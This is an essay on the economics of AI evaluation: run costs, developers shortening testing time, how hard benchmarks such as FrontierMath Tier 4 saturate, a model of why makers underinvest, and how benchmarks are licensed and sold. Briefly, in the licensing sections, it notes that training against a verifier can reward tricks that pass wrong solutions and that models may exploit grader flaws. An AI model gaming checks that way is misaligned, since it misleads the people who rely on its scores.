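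Spending more does not reliably produce a better score. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, one combination of model and scaffold scored 40% at a cost of $1,577, while another scored 42% for $171. A tester who wants to know the most a model can do has to try several combinations without knowing beforehand which ones will waste money.

Running a test once often gives too little evidence of how reliable an agent is. On τ-bench, which simulates customer service, an agent that succeeds in 60% of single runs may complete the same task in all eight of eight runs only 25% of the time. Running every test eight times would raise the cost of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard from $40,000 to about $320,000.

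Repeated runs add more to the bill when a test is already expensive. PaperBench, which asks an agent to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers, costs roughly $9,500 per agent. That includes about $8,000 for model use and $1,320 for an AI grader, with processor time making up the rest. Eight repeats cost more than $75,000. A stronger grading model would raise the grading bill to about $16,600 per pass, more than the cost of producing the work being graded. Because many groups could not afford the original, OpenAI, which built PaperBench, also made a version that checks the code without running it and costs about $4,200.

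Testers can make short-question benchmarks much cheaper to run by asking fewer questions. Researchers have cut MMLU from 14,000 questions to 100 while keeping the error in the score to about 2%. Savings on agent benchmarks have so far been only 2- to 3.5-fold, because each remaining task is still long and its result still varies from run to run.

FrontierMath Erdős, whose tasks are research problems, has a limit of $300 for each of 68 conjectures, so a full run costs about $20,000 per model. GPT-6 Astra's run must have cost nearly twice that, because Epoch AI had underestimated the model's prices. Adamczewski and Bloom put the total spending on Astra, including the extra attempts, at more than $220,000. Costs also varied widely on the same problem. Astra disproved one conjecture in all six attempts, once for $47 and once for $271.

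Staff time rarely appears in these accounts. First Proof's second batch needed at least 78 referee reports. If each report took eight hours, the referees' time would be worth about $62,000 at $100 an hour. Automatic grading needs less labour, but someone still has to read the logs. Hugging Face notes that errors in the test environment affected roughly 40% of runs on two of the leaderboard's benchmarks, and that a log review found leaked data in one scaffold, which the team then withdrew. An engineer who spent two weeks on these checks at $100 an hour would add $8,000.

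Many organisations also pay to run the same evaluations. A developer, a university group and an auditor may each test the same model on the same benchmark and publish only a final percentage. Hugging Face argues that sharing full logs in a common format would save more than known ways of shortening tests. This seems right for expensive agent tests, provided the logs don't reveal private tasks.

### Too little time

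Some testers have enough money but too little time. In July 2026, several told Axios that developers were giving them far less time with new models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Testers often share a single connection to the model with a cap on usage, so they cannot make up for the shorter deadline by running all their tests at once.

Long tasks are even harder to run when a developer limits testing time and simultaneous use. FrontierMath Erdős allows up to 72 hours per conjecture, so 68 attempts could take 204 days if run one after another. They could finish in three days if the developer allowed all of them to run at once. A tester with five days and a tight cap on simultaneous use has to drop tasks or cut them short. Either choice weakens the evidence, and a larger grant would not remove the limits.

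### Falling prices for the same performance

The price of a fixed level of performance, however, drops quickly. Cottier (2025) estimated in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that it falls by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the level. If GAIA's $2,829 run followed that trend, the same result would cost between about $3 and $314 a year later. That range is too wide to be much use for budgeting, and Cottier warned that the trend might not continue at that speed.

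The saving mostly benefits people who test late. A university group can repeat last year's experiment cheaply, but a safety tester needs to know what the newest model can do before its release, and new models are not necessarily cheaper. Astra's prices were about twice those of GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier OpenAI model in the same study. Reasoning models also tend to do better the more computing they use, so a tester looking for the upper limit of a model's ability has reason to keep spending more. Cottier guessed that thorough and timely evaluation would cost perhaps millions of dollars a year, and thought the falling price made it more urgent, because a dangerous ability that costs thousands of dollars to demonstrate today may soon be within almost anyone's budget.

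Cheaper models also do little to reduce the largest costs of building an evaluation. A model can help a dermatologist draft a case, but the dermatologist still charges $250 for each hour spent checking it.

### An illustrative budget

Epoch AI has not published what FrontierMath cost, so the following budget is an illustration for a test of about that size. Suppose a maker spends $600,000 on 300 tasks, at $2,000 each, the top of the usual range for training tasks. Review adds another $300,000, for a total of $900,000. Assuming the benchmark stays useful for 22 months, building it costs about $41,000 per month of use. If models saturate it after 11 months, the figure doubles to about $82,000.

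| Price per task | Total with review | Per month over 22 months | Per month over 11 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $90,000 | $4,100 | $8,200 |
| $2,000 | $900,000 | $41,000 | $82,000 |
| $20,000 | $9 million | $409,000 | $818,000 |

The allowance for review may be too small. If a second expert solved every task blind and took as long as the author, review would cost as much as writing, and the middle total would rise to $1.2 million. Two human baselines per task, at eight hours each and $100 an hour, would add another $480,000. The budget also leaves out repairs. If a third of the tasks turned out to be faulty and each took ten hours to fix at the same rate, the maker would need another $100,000, probably long after the original grant had run out.

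Running a benchmark could cost very little or more than all the costs above. One pass through 300 tasks costs about $550 at the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average of under $2 per run, but up to $90,000 at FrontierMath Erdős's limit of $300 per task. At that limit, testing ten models once each would cost as much as building the benchmark, and testing one new model a month for 22 months would cost nearly $2 million, even without repeat runs.

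## Why hard benchmarks lose their value and why too few are made

The monthly cost of a benchmark depends on how long it stays useful, and the best-known hard ones have recently lasted one to two years. Replacing them costs money, and most people who benefit from a good benchmark never pay for it. *The Benchmark Ceiling* combines both problems in one economic theory. The arithmetic is simple, but the conclusions rest on some assumptions that nobody has measured.

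### How long hard tests have lasted

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November 2024 because models were already doing too well on older mathematics tests. The best models at the time scored under 2% on it. The Chinese technology news site 量子位 reports in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that the mathematician Terence Tao thought the hardest problems might take AI several years to solve. In July 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems, and wrote that AI might not solve some of them for decades.

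The best score on Tier 4 was about 5% at first. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported a rise to 13% with OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported 38% with GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for the next generation, reported a score of 98%. That month Astra also solved the one problem no earlier model had solved, and Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated, 14 months after its release. Jay Pantone, who wrote that problem, said earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, but Astra's solution was close to his own.

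Epoch AI counts a problem as solved once any model has solved it in any attempt, which is easier than solving the whole set in a single run. A model that solves a problem in one run out of ten has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in 32 runs. Still, repeated runs alone did not allow older models to solve every problem. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that GPT-5 solved 46% of the problems at least once in 32 runs, and that all but one of those were already recorded as solved. Part of the later rise came from corrections to the test. GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% score was on the first version of Tier 4, and Epoch AI has since corrected or removed 19 of those 50 problems.

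GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions finished in late 2023, lasted about as long. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI thinks models didn't really saturate it until late 2025. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, by a METR researcher, dates its saturation to around early 2025. The dates differ this much because nobody has set the score at which a test stops being useful.

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) propose measuring saturation by whether the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores is larger than the margin of error. By this measure, 29 of the 60 text benchmarks they studied were highly saturated. The share was 43% among benchmarks less than two years old and 55% among those more than five years old, a difference that could be due to chance. New benchmarks are therefore not safe from saturation. Some of the 29 may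 distinguish between top models again, however, because the rule also catches tests on which the top five models all have similarly low scores, and a better model could score well above the others.

Akhtar and her co-workers also found less saturation in larger tests, but their formula partly guarantees this. If the best model scores 90% and the fifth best 88% on a test of 400 questions, their saturation index is 0.96 out of 1, which they class as very high. The same two scores on 40,000 questions give 0.66, or moderate. Their finding that expert-written tests hold up better than others of the same age is more encouraging for makers of hard benchmarks. However, expert-written tests also tend to be younger, which makes the comparison difficult.

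### How a task stops separating models

In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang treat a benchmark score as a noisy measurement:

s = q + ξ + ε/B

Here s is the model's score and q is its true quality. ξ (xi) is systematic error, such as the boost a model gets from having seen the answers in training, and ε (epsilon) is random error. B is the benchmark's validity, meaning how well it distinguishes the leading models. The paper's first proposition, which follows directly from the formula, is that halving B doubles the random part of the error.

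METR had a similar problem in early 2026. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. Claude Opus 4.6 solved more than 80% of METR's tasks, leaving few that could show the limit of its ability. METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, with an upper confidence limit of 60 hours. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of the preceding months was real or a statistical artefact.

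Validity comes from the individual tasks. A task's power to separate models is

d = φ(θ − c)(1 − z)

where θ (theta) is the task's difficulty, c is the ability of the leading models on the same scale, and z is exposure, which runs from 0 for a task no developer has seen to 1 for one that is useless because models or their makers already know it. The function φ (phi) is highest when difficulty equals ability and falls away on both sides. B is the sum of d over all the tasks, with each task weighted by its importance.

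This example uses a bell curve, φ(x) = exp(−x²/2), because Esposito and Zhang do not choose a particular φ. A task of difficulty 2 has a power of 1 when the leading models' ability is also 2. When their ability reaches 4, the task's power falls to about 0.14, or about 0.07 if the task is also half exposed (z = 0.5). The table shows a benchmark of three unexposed tasks with equal weights.

| Task difficulty (θ) | Power when c = 2 | Power when c = 4 | Power when c = 6 |
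|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Validity of the whole benchmark (B) | 1.74 | 1.74 | 0.15 |

Between c = 2 and c = 4 the benchmark loses nothing overall, because the hardest task comes into range as the easiest drops out. By c = 6 it has lost over 90% of its validity, the random error is about 12 times as large, and the hardest task supplies 92% of the remaining information. Most test makers would agree with the second proposition, that the useful signal moves into the tasks closest to the leading models' ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point without the algebra, that a test can compare models only while their scores are somewhere in the middle.

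A single number for ability is a simplification, but it has some basis. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) notes that models' scores in quite different subjects rise and fall together, though the correlation is imperfect. In Epoch AI's combined index, which puts many benchmarks on one scale, GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164. But Jaeho Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Fable 5.1 led on software by 167 to 164. Uneven ability matters for the cost of new tests because test makers can look for subjects in which models are still weak.

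### Whether replacements must cost more

The third proposition concerns C(θ), the lowest cost of writing a task of difficulty θ. Esposito and Zhang assume that C is convex, so each further step in difficulty adds more to the cost than the last. If a task costs θ² thousand dollars, tasks of difficulty 2, 4 and 6 cost $4,000, $16,000 and $36,000. A useful new task must have a difficulty close to c, the ability of the leading models, so its cost is roughly C(c), which rises increasingly fast as models improve.

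The reason, according to Esposito and Zhang, is a shortage of people who can write very hard tasks. The work requires deep knowledge of the subject, judgement that nobody can write down as rules, and an understanding of how AI models fail and how to design a fair test. Few people have all of these, and training more takes years. Ten thousand less expert writers cannot replace a hundred excellent ones, they argue, because the larger group would mostly produce tasks the models can already do.

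That is plausible for questions that need an expert's answer key. The micro1 pay records show only a moderate premium for difficulty, but harder tasks also tend to take longer to write, check and baseline. But *The Benchmark Ceiling* assumes the shape of the cost curve rather than estimating it.

Some very hard tests have been fairly cheap to write. FrontierMath Erdős, for example, reused problems that Bloom had catalogued, and most of the Lean statements came from a public library. Mathematicians had failed for decades to solve the problems, so Epoch AI had evidence of their difficulty at no extra cost.

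Epoch AI also showed in May 2026 that a task that is easy for people can be hard for models. Its staff laid out and labelled the pieces of an IKEA furniture kit, then asked models which step of the instructions first used each piece. The top models got about 40% right, while people seemed able to do it in well under half an hour. Burnham thinks one person can still build an interesting test of visual reasoning in a week.

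Neither route offers lasting protection. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the latest in a series of puzzle tests that Burnham had put in much the same category as the furniture task. By Epoch AI's count, 17 of the 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős had solutions less than two months after the benchmark was announced. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) reports that AI, alone or with mathematicians, solved dozens of open problems within a few months, and the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous of all, was resolved in November. Mathematicians will pose new problems, but they cannot quickly produce ones that have resisted experts for fifty years. First Proof avoids this shortage by using fresh research problems, but it needs a new set for every batch. In its third batch, First Proof found that each of the ten problems was solved by at least one AI system.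 The next batch is due in January 2027.

AI assistance could also slow the rise in costs. If a new task would take an expert four times as many hours as an old one without AI, the cost still doubles when AI doubles the expert's speed, and stays the same when AI quadruples it. Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI guessed that AI doubles his own speed. He also sees progress in thinking up tasks, which is the slow part. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were already better than their predecessors at suggesting programs for MirrorCode. Burnham guesses that he will be able to get a benchmark in a given field just by asking an AI in six months to three years, probably nearer three.

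The tests that safety evaluators most want, which involve long tasks and human baselines, have become more expensive. It is an open question whether their costs must keep rising, and at an increasing rate.

### Who collects the benefit

The fourth proposition is that private makers invest too little in validity. A maker has reason to invest as much as society would want if it can collect the benchmark's full value to everyone who uses the results, but it invests less if it can collect only part of that value.

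Suppose V = 10 ln B, so that each extra unit of validity is worth less than the one before. Suppose each unit of investment I adds one unit of validity (B = I), and investing I costs I²/2. Society should keep investing until one more unit costs as much as it is worth, which happens when 10/I = I, or I = √10 ≈ 3.16. A maker with α = 0.2 stops when 2/I = I, or I = √2 ≈ 1.41, which reduces society's net benefit from about 6.5 to about 2.5.

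The size of the shortfall depends heavily on α. In this example, a maker that collects half the benefit invests 71% of the ideal amount, and one that collects a twentieth invests 22%. The maker with α = 0.2 loses money because it spends 1 and collects only 0.69, though this is partly because the example arbitrarily gives a benchmark with B = 1 no value. The theory covers only how much a maker should invest, but a maker also has to know whether it can stay in business.

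Esposito and Zhang expect α to be low because they regard a benchmark that has become a public standard as a public good, meaning that one person can use it without leaving less for others and nobody can be shut out of it. Published scores fit this definition well, but tasks do not, because their owner can refuse access and because they can become less useful as each test gives somebody a chance to see them. OpenAI, for instance, paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, while anyone can look up the scores on Epoch AI's website. Companies can also withhold results. According to *The Price of Progress* (2025), private firms such as Artificial Analysis, which tests many models, publish some of their information and withhold the rest, including benchmark costs and historical prices.

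A benchmark maker that can deny access can charge for it, so α depends partly on how the maker sells the benchmark. But charging can also exclude users who would benefit. Suppose the auditors charge $50,000 for the results of their ledger test, and a regulator would gain $20,000 from seeing them. The regulator won't buy the results, even though sharing them would cost almost nothing.

The theory assumes underinvestment more than it proves it. Underinvestment follows from the algebra once α is below 1, but the algebra is no evidence about the real value of α. Esposito and Zhang list that value among the questions for future research, along with the social value of one more hard task. In some cases α could even be above 1. If a developer wins customers from a rival by topping a leaderboard, its gain is largely the rival's loss, so it may spend more on a flattering benchmark than the benchmark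 is worth to society.

Developers cited 231 benchmarks in 2025, so it is difficult to argue that benchmarks in general are scarce. Hard, well-checked ones do seem to be. The best evidence for this is indirect and comes from auditors, who have found high error rates in several prominent tests. If the makers had borne the full cost of those errors, they would probably have spent more on checking.

Users also seem to be paying for substitutes. Companies that deploy AI often have people review its output, which *The Benchmark Ceiling* describes as a costly way to make up for weak tests. Each company learns about its own use of a model and shares little with the others, so ten banks may each pay to discover that the same model misreads the same kind of ledger.

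### The case that benchmarks will survive

In an essay on running out of benchmarks, the METR researcher expected that, at the pace of early 2026, no score on a benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous abilities in the leading models by mid-2027. New benchmarks take so long to build that models may saturate them before they are finished.

Burnham and Adamczewski, who build benchmarks for a living, disagree with this pessimism. Burnham told the Epoch AI podcast that this is almost a golden age of benchmarking, because more capable models give tests more to measure. He points out that people had similar worries when GPT-4 mastered simple language tasks and again when reasoning models arrived, and that test makers found harder tasks both times. He says people can make new benchmarks as long as someone can spend half a day trying and failing to get an AI to do a useful job.

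Demand for hard benchmarks should grow as AI becomes more important. Epoch AI's list of questions for benchmarks includes whether AI can do whole jobs, carry out AI research, and learn from experience during use. The answers matter to investors, employers and governments. Adamczewski adds that if models had saturated every other test, the one team with an unsaturated benchmark would have something extremely valuable.

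Private makers still invest too little in benchmarks when demand grows. If the value of a benchmark in the earlier example triples to 30 ln B, the best investment for society rises from 3.16 to 5.48, and the best investment for the private maker rises from 1.41 to 2.45. The maker still spends only 45% of the ideal amount, and the gap between the two amounts is wider. Burnham and Adamczewski, who argue that benchmarks have a future, and Esposito and Zhang, who argue that makers will spend too little on them, could therefore both be right.

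Burnham suggests judging the cost of benchmarks as a percentage of AI companies' revenue. By that measure, the cost is tiny. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue that spent 0.1% of it on outside benchmarks would spend $20 million, enough for about 22 sets of 300 tasks at the illustrative budget's $900,000 per set. The developer can afford this, but it may prefer to spend the money on tests it controls. Burnham assumes that developers have well-funded internal tests and are not waiting for results from small outside groups.

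More money could also speed up benchmark development somewhat. Adamczewski thinks three engineers would have finished MirrorCode much faster. He is less sure that a team of 20 would gain as much by growing to 50 or 100.

Burnham argues that a benchmark can be worth building even if models saturate it on the day of its release, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a definite finding about what models can do. Akhtar and colleagues similarly argue that a near-perfect score on a valid test may simply mean that models have mastered the task. If a model solves all 200 ledgers, a bank learns something useful about the work it can hand over.

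For safety, developers usually need evidence of what a model cannot do. A perfect score sets a minimum on a model's ability but no maximum. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the model had already reached the top scores on the tests it had used to rule out a higher risk level for earlier models. Anthropic instead asked 16 of its researchers whether Opus 4.6 could fully replace an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company, and they said no. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* notes that outsiders may understandably distrust a developer's survey of its own staff.

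Statistical methods can extract more information from existing tests. Ho and colleagues built Epoch AI's combined index because most benchmarks saturate too quickly to show long-run trends. The index can still rank models that have all mastered an older test, but only if it includes newer tests that are still hard enough to separate them.

The pessimist also suggests controlled studies of how much AI helps people with real work, surveys of experts, and outside auditors with access to company information. Burnham similarly expects benchmarks to become more like repeated case studies in real workplaces, judged by people. He accepts that this will cost more and that testers will no longer be able to run every new model the day it comes out.

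## How benchmarks are sold and licensed, and whether sales cover the costs

A maker that relies on sales has to earn back the cost of a benchmark before models saturate it. The $900,000 benchmark in the illustrative budget would need about $41,000 in sales every month, plus enough to cover the cost of running the tests. Makers sell different products because some customers want to own the tasks and others only want to know how their models did on them.

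| Form of sale | What the buyer gets | What the seller keeps | What spoils it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned benchmark | Tasks made to order, often with ownership | The fee, and sometimes a holdout set | Outsiders distrust a test that the tested company owns |
| Paid access to a grader | A way to check its own model's answers | The grader, and the right to sell access again | Solutions use up the problems, and models may exploit flaws in the grader |
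| Licence to private tasks | The tasks themselves | Ownership, unless the sale is exclusive | A customer trains on the tasks |
| Private test report | Scores and an analysis of failures | The tasks and answers | Customers learn the tasks from repeated tests |
| Public leaderboard that advertises paid services | Free scores, and a reason to hire the maker for other work | The tasks and the publicity | Readers suspect that the maker's customers have an advantage |

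### Commissioned benchmarks

A commission is the safest sale for the maker, because the customer agrees to pay before anyone writes the tasks. If models saturate the benchmark a month after delivery, the customer bears the loss. The customer often owns the benchmark as well. OpenAI owns the 300 problems it commissioned for FrontierMath and, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, has the statements and solutions of all but 50.

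Epoch AI also offers other customers custom benchmarks, hour-long calls with its analysts and monthly briefings. Its *Funders* page says Epoch AI tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants, to avoid subsidising its customers' work, and puts any profit mainly into public research. The page lists METR as a customer for a software engineering benchmark in 2025 and OpenAI as a customer for an audit of FrontierMath's data in 2026, the year of the large correction, but gives no prices. Benchmark makers can therefore sometimes sell maintenance as well as the original tasks.

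Much smaller organisations also depend on commissions. *Third-Party Evals* describes the first year of Harmony Intelligence, a start-up with four research engineers that tests models for catastrophic risks. Its customers were two leading developers, one government and one research funder. If each engineer cost $200,000 a year, those four customers would have had to pay an average of $200,000 each to cover salaries alone. A company of that size needs only a handful of commissions, but losing one could leave it unable to pay an engineer.

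### The FrontierMath: Open Problems licence

Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems is a set of unsolved problems whose solutions a computer program can check. Anyone can read the problems and give them to a model, but Epoch AI charges for the verifier programs, which let a buyer check its model's attempts without sending each one to Epoch AI.

Epoch AI set out the main terms when it released the pilot. It charges an undisclosed fee and promises to grant access uniformly and never exclusively. If a verifier accepts a solution from a buyer's model, the buyer must tell Epoch AI and the mathematician who contributed the problem. The three then share the right to publish the solution. The mathematician may keep working on the problem and could solve it first.

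Developers must report solutions because a problem no longer works as a test once it has been solved. Otherwise, a developer could solve a problem in private, train its next model on the solution, and let the new model appear to make the discovery by itself. Reporting the solution lets Epoch AI retire the problem. But the duty covers only successes, so if a developer tried a problem 5,000 times and succeeded once, the public would learn about the success but not necessarily about the 4,999 failures.

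Equal access prevents any developer from buying an advantage over its rivals, but it also means Epoch AI can't charge a premium for exclusivity. If that premium were as large as it is for training tasks, Epoch AI would need four or five ordinary customers to earn as much as it would from one exclusive customer. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed OpenAI as the only buyer.

The published terms do not forbid a buyer from using a verifier to train a model. Training on most tests would spoil them because the model could memorise the answers, but an unsolved problem has no known answer to memorise. If a model finds the right polynomial by training against the verifier, it has still found something that mathematicians couldn't. However, training also rewards any trick that gets a wrong solution past the verifier, which is one more reason for Epoch AI to have a mathematician confirm each solution.

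Developers can get some of the benefit without paying, which limits how much Epoch AI can charge. In August 2026 a researcher at Anthropic reported a solution to one of the problems, a Hadamard matrix of order 668, and credited three people and Claude. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Anthropic had not bought access to the verifiers and had little need to, because a short program can check the matrix by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows. Epoch AI also invites anyone with a solution to email it, and says it will do its best to run the verifier promptly.

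Paid access is worth more when the verifier needs specialised mathematical software, or when a developer wants to check thousands of attempts. Epoch AI says the proceeds help pay for the benchmark, whose main cost is paying mathematicians. If each of the 50 problems cost $10,000 to write, review and equip with a verifier, which is only a guess, a single buyer would have to pay $500,000 to cover the cost, or five buyers $100,000 each. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy, supported the work, so Epoch AI did not have to recover the whole cost from buyers.

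### Licences and bans on training

A customer who receives the tasks themselves can train on them, so the seller has to trust the customer or find some legal protection. Scale AI tried several kinds of protection with SWE-bench Pro, its benchmark of 1,865 software tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes a public set of 731 tasks that anyone can download, a similar held-out set of 858 that Scale AI keeps private, and a commercial set of 276 based on code that Scale AI bought from start-ups. Scale AI publishes models' scores on the commercial set but cannot release the code for legal reasons.

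The public tasks come from projects with copyleft licences, such as the GPL. These let anyone use and change the code, but anyone who distributes a program based on it must generally release that program's code on the same terms. Deng and colleagues reason that developers of commercial models will avoid training on such code. This protection costs the benchmark maker nothing, but it works only if developers believe the licence applies to training and care enough to filter the code out. Keeping tasks secret is safer, but it prevents outsiders from checking the commercial set for broken tasks.

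Models do worse on the private code. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% on the public set and 17.8% on the commercial set, while GPT-5 scored 23.1% and 14.9%. The models may have seen some of the public code in training, or the start-ups' code may be harder to work with. The held-out tasks could help show whether developers have tuned their models to the public ones, but Scale Labs does not plan to put those results on its public leaderboards.

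Mercor, the supplier of experts, explicitly forbids anyone to scrape the tasks in its APEX-Agents benchmark or use them for training. The tasks cover work in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, and version 1.1 has 240 of them, each with a reference answer. Mercor also releases them under CC BY 4.0, a standard licence that normally lets people reuse material for any purpose if they give credit, so developers may be unsure which terms apply.

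Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* is also unclear about how much of the original benchmark is open. One passage says that the entire dataset of 480 tasks is available, but another says that only a subset is open and that the full set stays private so that models can't train on it. Readers would need to know which is true to judge how far to trust a high score.

A ban on training is hard to enforce even when the wording is clear, because the same task and grader can be used to test a model, to train it by reinforcement learning, or to produce worked examples for it to imitate. One founder told Barber and Denain that it would be pretty hard to say how much customers used their company's environments for each kind of training. A seller who can't tell that will also struggle to find out whether a customer has trained on tasks licensed only for testing.

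### Test reports and public leaderboards

Selling a report instead of the tasks avoids much of this trouble. The auditors could run a developer's model on their ledgers, tell the developer which kinds of mistake the model missed, and then run the same test for the next customer. The report is worth less to the developer than the ledgers would be, because the developer can't train on the ledgers directly.

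Arena has built the best-documented business of this kind. Visitors to its website give a prompt to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Arena uses the votes to rank models on a free public leaderboard. In September 2025 the company, then called LMArena, began selling more detailed results to developers and other businesses. According to LMArena's *New Product*, customers get an in-depth evaluation based on the votes, samples of the underlying feedback, and a guaranteed delivery time. The company promised to use the same method for every model, whether or not its developer pays, and to reserve a sizable share of comparisons for publicly available and open-source models.

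*$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, by the investment research firm Sacra, reports that Arena charges customers by the number of prompts and votes they use. Its five million evaluators work for free. Mercor, by comparison, charges developers $60 to $200 an hour for experts to judge their models' answers. Arena's visitors also keep submitting new prompts, so it doesn't have to replace an outdated set of tasks every year or two.

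Most makers of hard tests can't copy this. A visitor can say which of two emails reads better but probably can't say which of two proofs in algebraic geometry is correct. People also have little reason to spend three days grading a research problem without pay, though they might spend a minute comparing two recipes.

Vals AI and Artificial Analysis are closer to ordinary testing laboratories. Sacra's *Vals AI Independent Evaluation Lab* describes Vals as a business built around private tasks for companies that want evidence a model can do their work. Artificial Analysis publishes rankings that combine quality with price and speed. These help a company choose a model but are weaker evidence of how well it would do that company's work. A business like Vals could sell ten banks an auditing test built on ledgers without giving any of them the ledgers.

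Data companies often publish benchmarks to promote the data and services they sell. Mercor ranks models for free on its APEX-Agents page, where it also offers to license more than 50,000 other tasks and provide samples the same day. Its benchmark pages also invite visitors to commission custom evaluations or buy training data from the team behind the benchmark. Scale AI also publishes leaderboards, and its main business is supplying data.

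A leaderboard is a sensible advertisement for a company like Mercor, because it shows developers where their models fail and the company sells material that could help. At the usual prices for training tasks, the 480 tasks in APEX-Agents would be worth between $96,000 and $960,000. Industry professionals also spent five to ten days building each of the 33 simulated projects in which the tasks take place. Even if all this cost Mercor $2 million, that would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue at its recent rate of more than $1 billion a year.

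### Why training pays better

Developers buy far more tasks for training than for testing. One start-up employee whom Barber and Denain interviewed guessed that the ratio was ten or twenty to one, and the contracts that other interviewees described are consistent with that. A researcher had seen contracts of $300,000 to $500,000, and a founder said contracts were often worth seven figures a quarter. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments in a year.

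Suppose the auditors' 200 ledgers cost $600,000 to write and review, in line with the earlier budget. Suppose also that each ledger would sell for $2,000 as a training task, and that customers would pay $20,000 for a test report.

| What the auditors sell | Income | Income minus the $600,000 cost |
|---|---|---|
| 20 test reports | $400,000 | −$200,000 |
| Training licences to two developers | $800,000 | $200,000 |
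| An exclusive training licence to one developer | $1.6 million to $2 million | $1 million to $1.4 million |

The report price is invented, so the result in the first row could easily be better or worse. At that price, the auditors would need to sell 80 to 100 reports to earn as much as they would from one exclusive licence, and they would have to pay for running each test. Non-exclusive training licences would earn as much as the exclusive one only if four or five developers bought them. Few companies train the most capable models, so an exclusive sale will often look like the better offer.

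After such a sale, the ledgers are no longer much use as a test. The buyer's next model may solve 195 of them because it was trained on them, so a bank can't tell whether the model would do as well on an unfamiliar company's books. Other developers' scores are still informative, but nobody can fairly compare them with the buyer's. The auditors may also lose the right to use the ledgers.

If the auditors sold the ledgers as a test for two years, until models had saturated it, the leading developers probably wouldn't want to buy them for training afterwards. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that a developer might discard a training task once a model succeeded about 70% of the time. So a task is useful for training at about the same time as it is useful for comparing models. Developers with weaker models might still buy the old ledgers. One founder said that such developers tend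 to be more interested in worked examples, which the auditors could supply from their answer key.

A data company can also keep one set of tasks for its leaderboard and sell others. Mercor, for example, could keep the APEX-Agents tasks secret while licensing its catalogue of 50,000 tasks. At the usual prices, one customer licensing the whole catalogue would pay $10 million to $100 million, though a customer that large would presumably get a discount.

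This protects the answers, but the score may still favour the company's customers. Mercor says the same network of experts built both the benchmark and the tasks it licenses. A model trained on thousands of those tasks may learn what these lawyers and bankers like to see in a memo, and the benchmark's grading criteria may reward it for this. Some of that would be real skill, since a bank also wants memos that bankers like. But a rival model could give equally good advice in a style the criteria don't reward, and rank lower.

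The training market also competes for the people who make tests. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought the people best at creating training tasks were probably those who create benchmarks that get used. A founder had seen developers do substantially more of this work in-house, which saves them the vendor's margin and keeps their plans secret. Someone who makes a successful hard benchmark is therefore a good candidate for a job making training tasks instead of public benchmarks.

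### The argument that independent evaluators fail

In 2025 the AI researcher Thomas Liao argued that independent evaluation start-ups fail because their staff leave, they have few customers, and developers optimise their models against public tests. These problems can make one another worse. If a start-up publishes a test to become known, developers may optimise for it before the start-up has found many customers. The start-up then needs its best staff to write a replacement, but developers may be offering them jobs.

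In spring 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that companies were slow to buy evaluation software. Weights & Biases, an established seller of tools for building AI models, had offered an evaluation product called Weave for about a year. Weave supplied only 2% of the company's $50 million in annualised revenue, or about $1 million a year. Companies that specialised in evaluation software also had modest revenue.

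These companies mostly sold tools for customers to test their own software, so their results are only indirect evidence about the market for hard benchmarks. They also faced competition that a maker of expert-written tests does not. Sacra's *Product Bundling Shrinks Standalone Evals* points out that OpenAI and Google now include evaluation tools in the platforms their customers already use. A bank can get software for running the ledger test this way, but it still needs someone to write the ledgers.

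Arena's sales are the main evidence against Liao's view. *LMArena Raises $150 Million*, a company announcement, put Arena's annualised revenue at more than $30 million in December 2025, less than four months after it started selling evaluations. By June 2026 the figure had reached $100 million, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Annualised revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so the June figure means about $8.3 million a month. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, acknowledged that customers pay for what they use and haven't promised to keep buying.

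Arena's revenue growth since then is harder to judge. When it raised another $200 million in October at a $3.1 billion valuation, it still described its annualised revenue only as more than $100 million, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Revenue may have levelled off, or the company may have chosen not to publish a newer figure.

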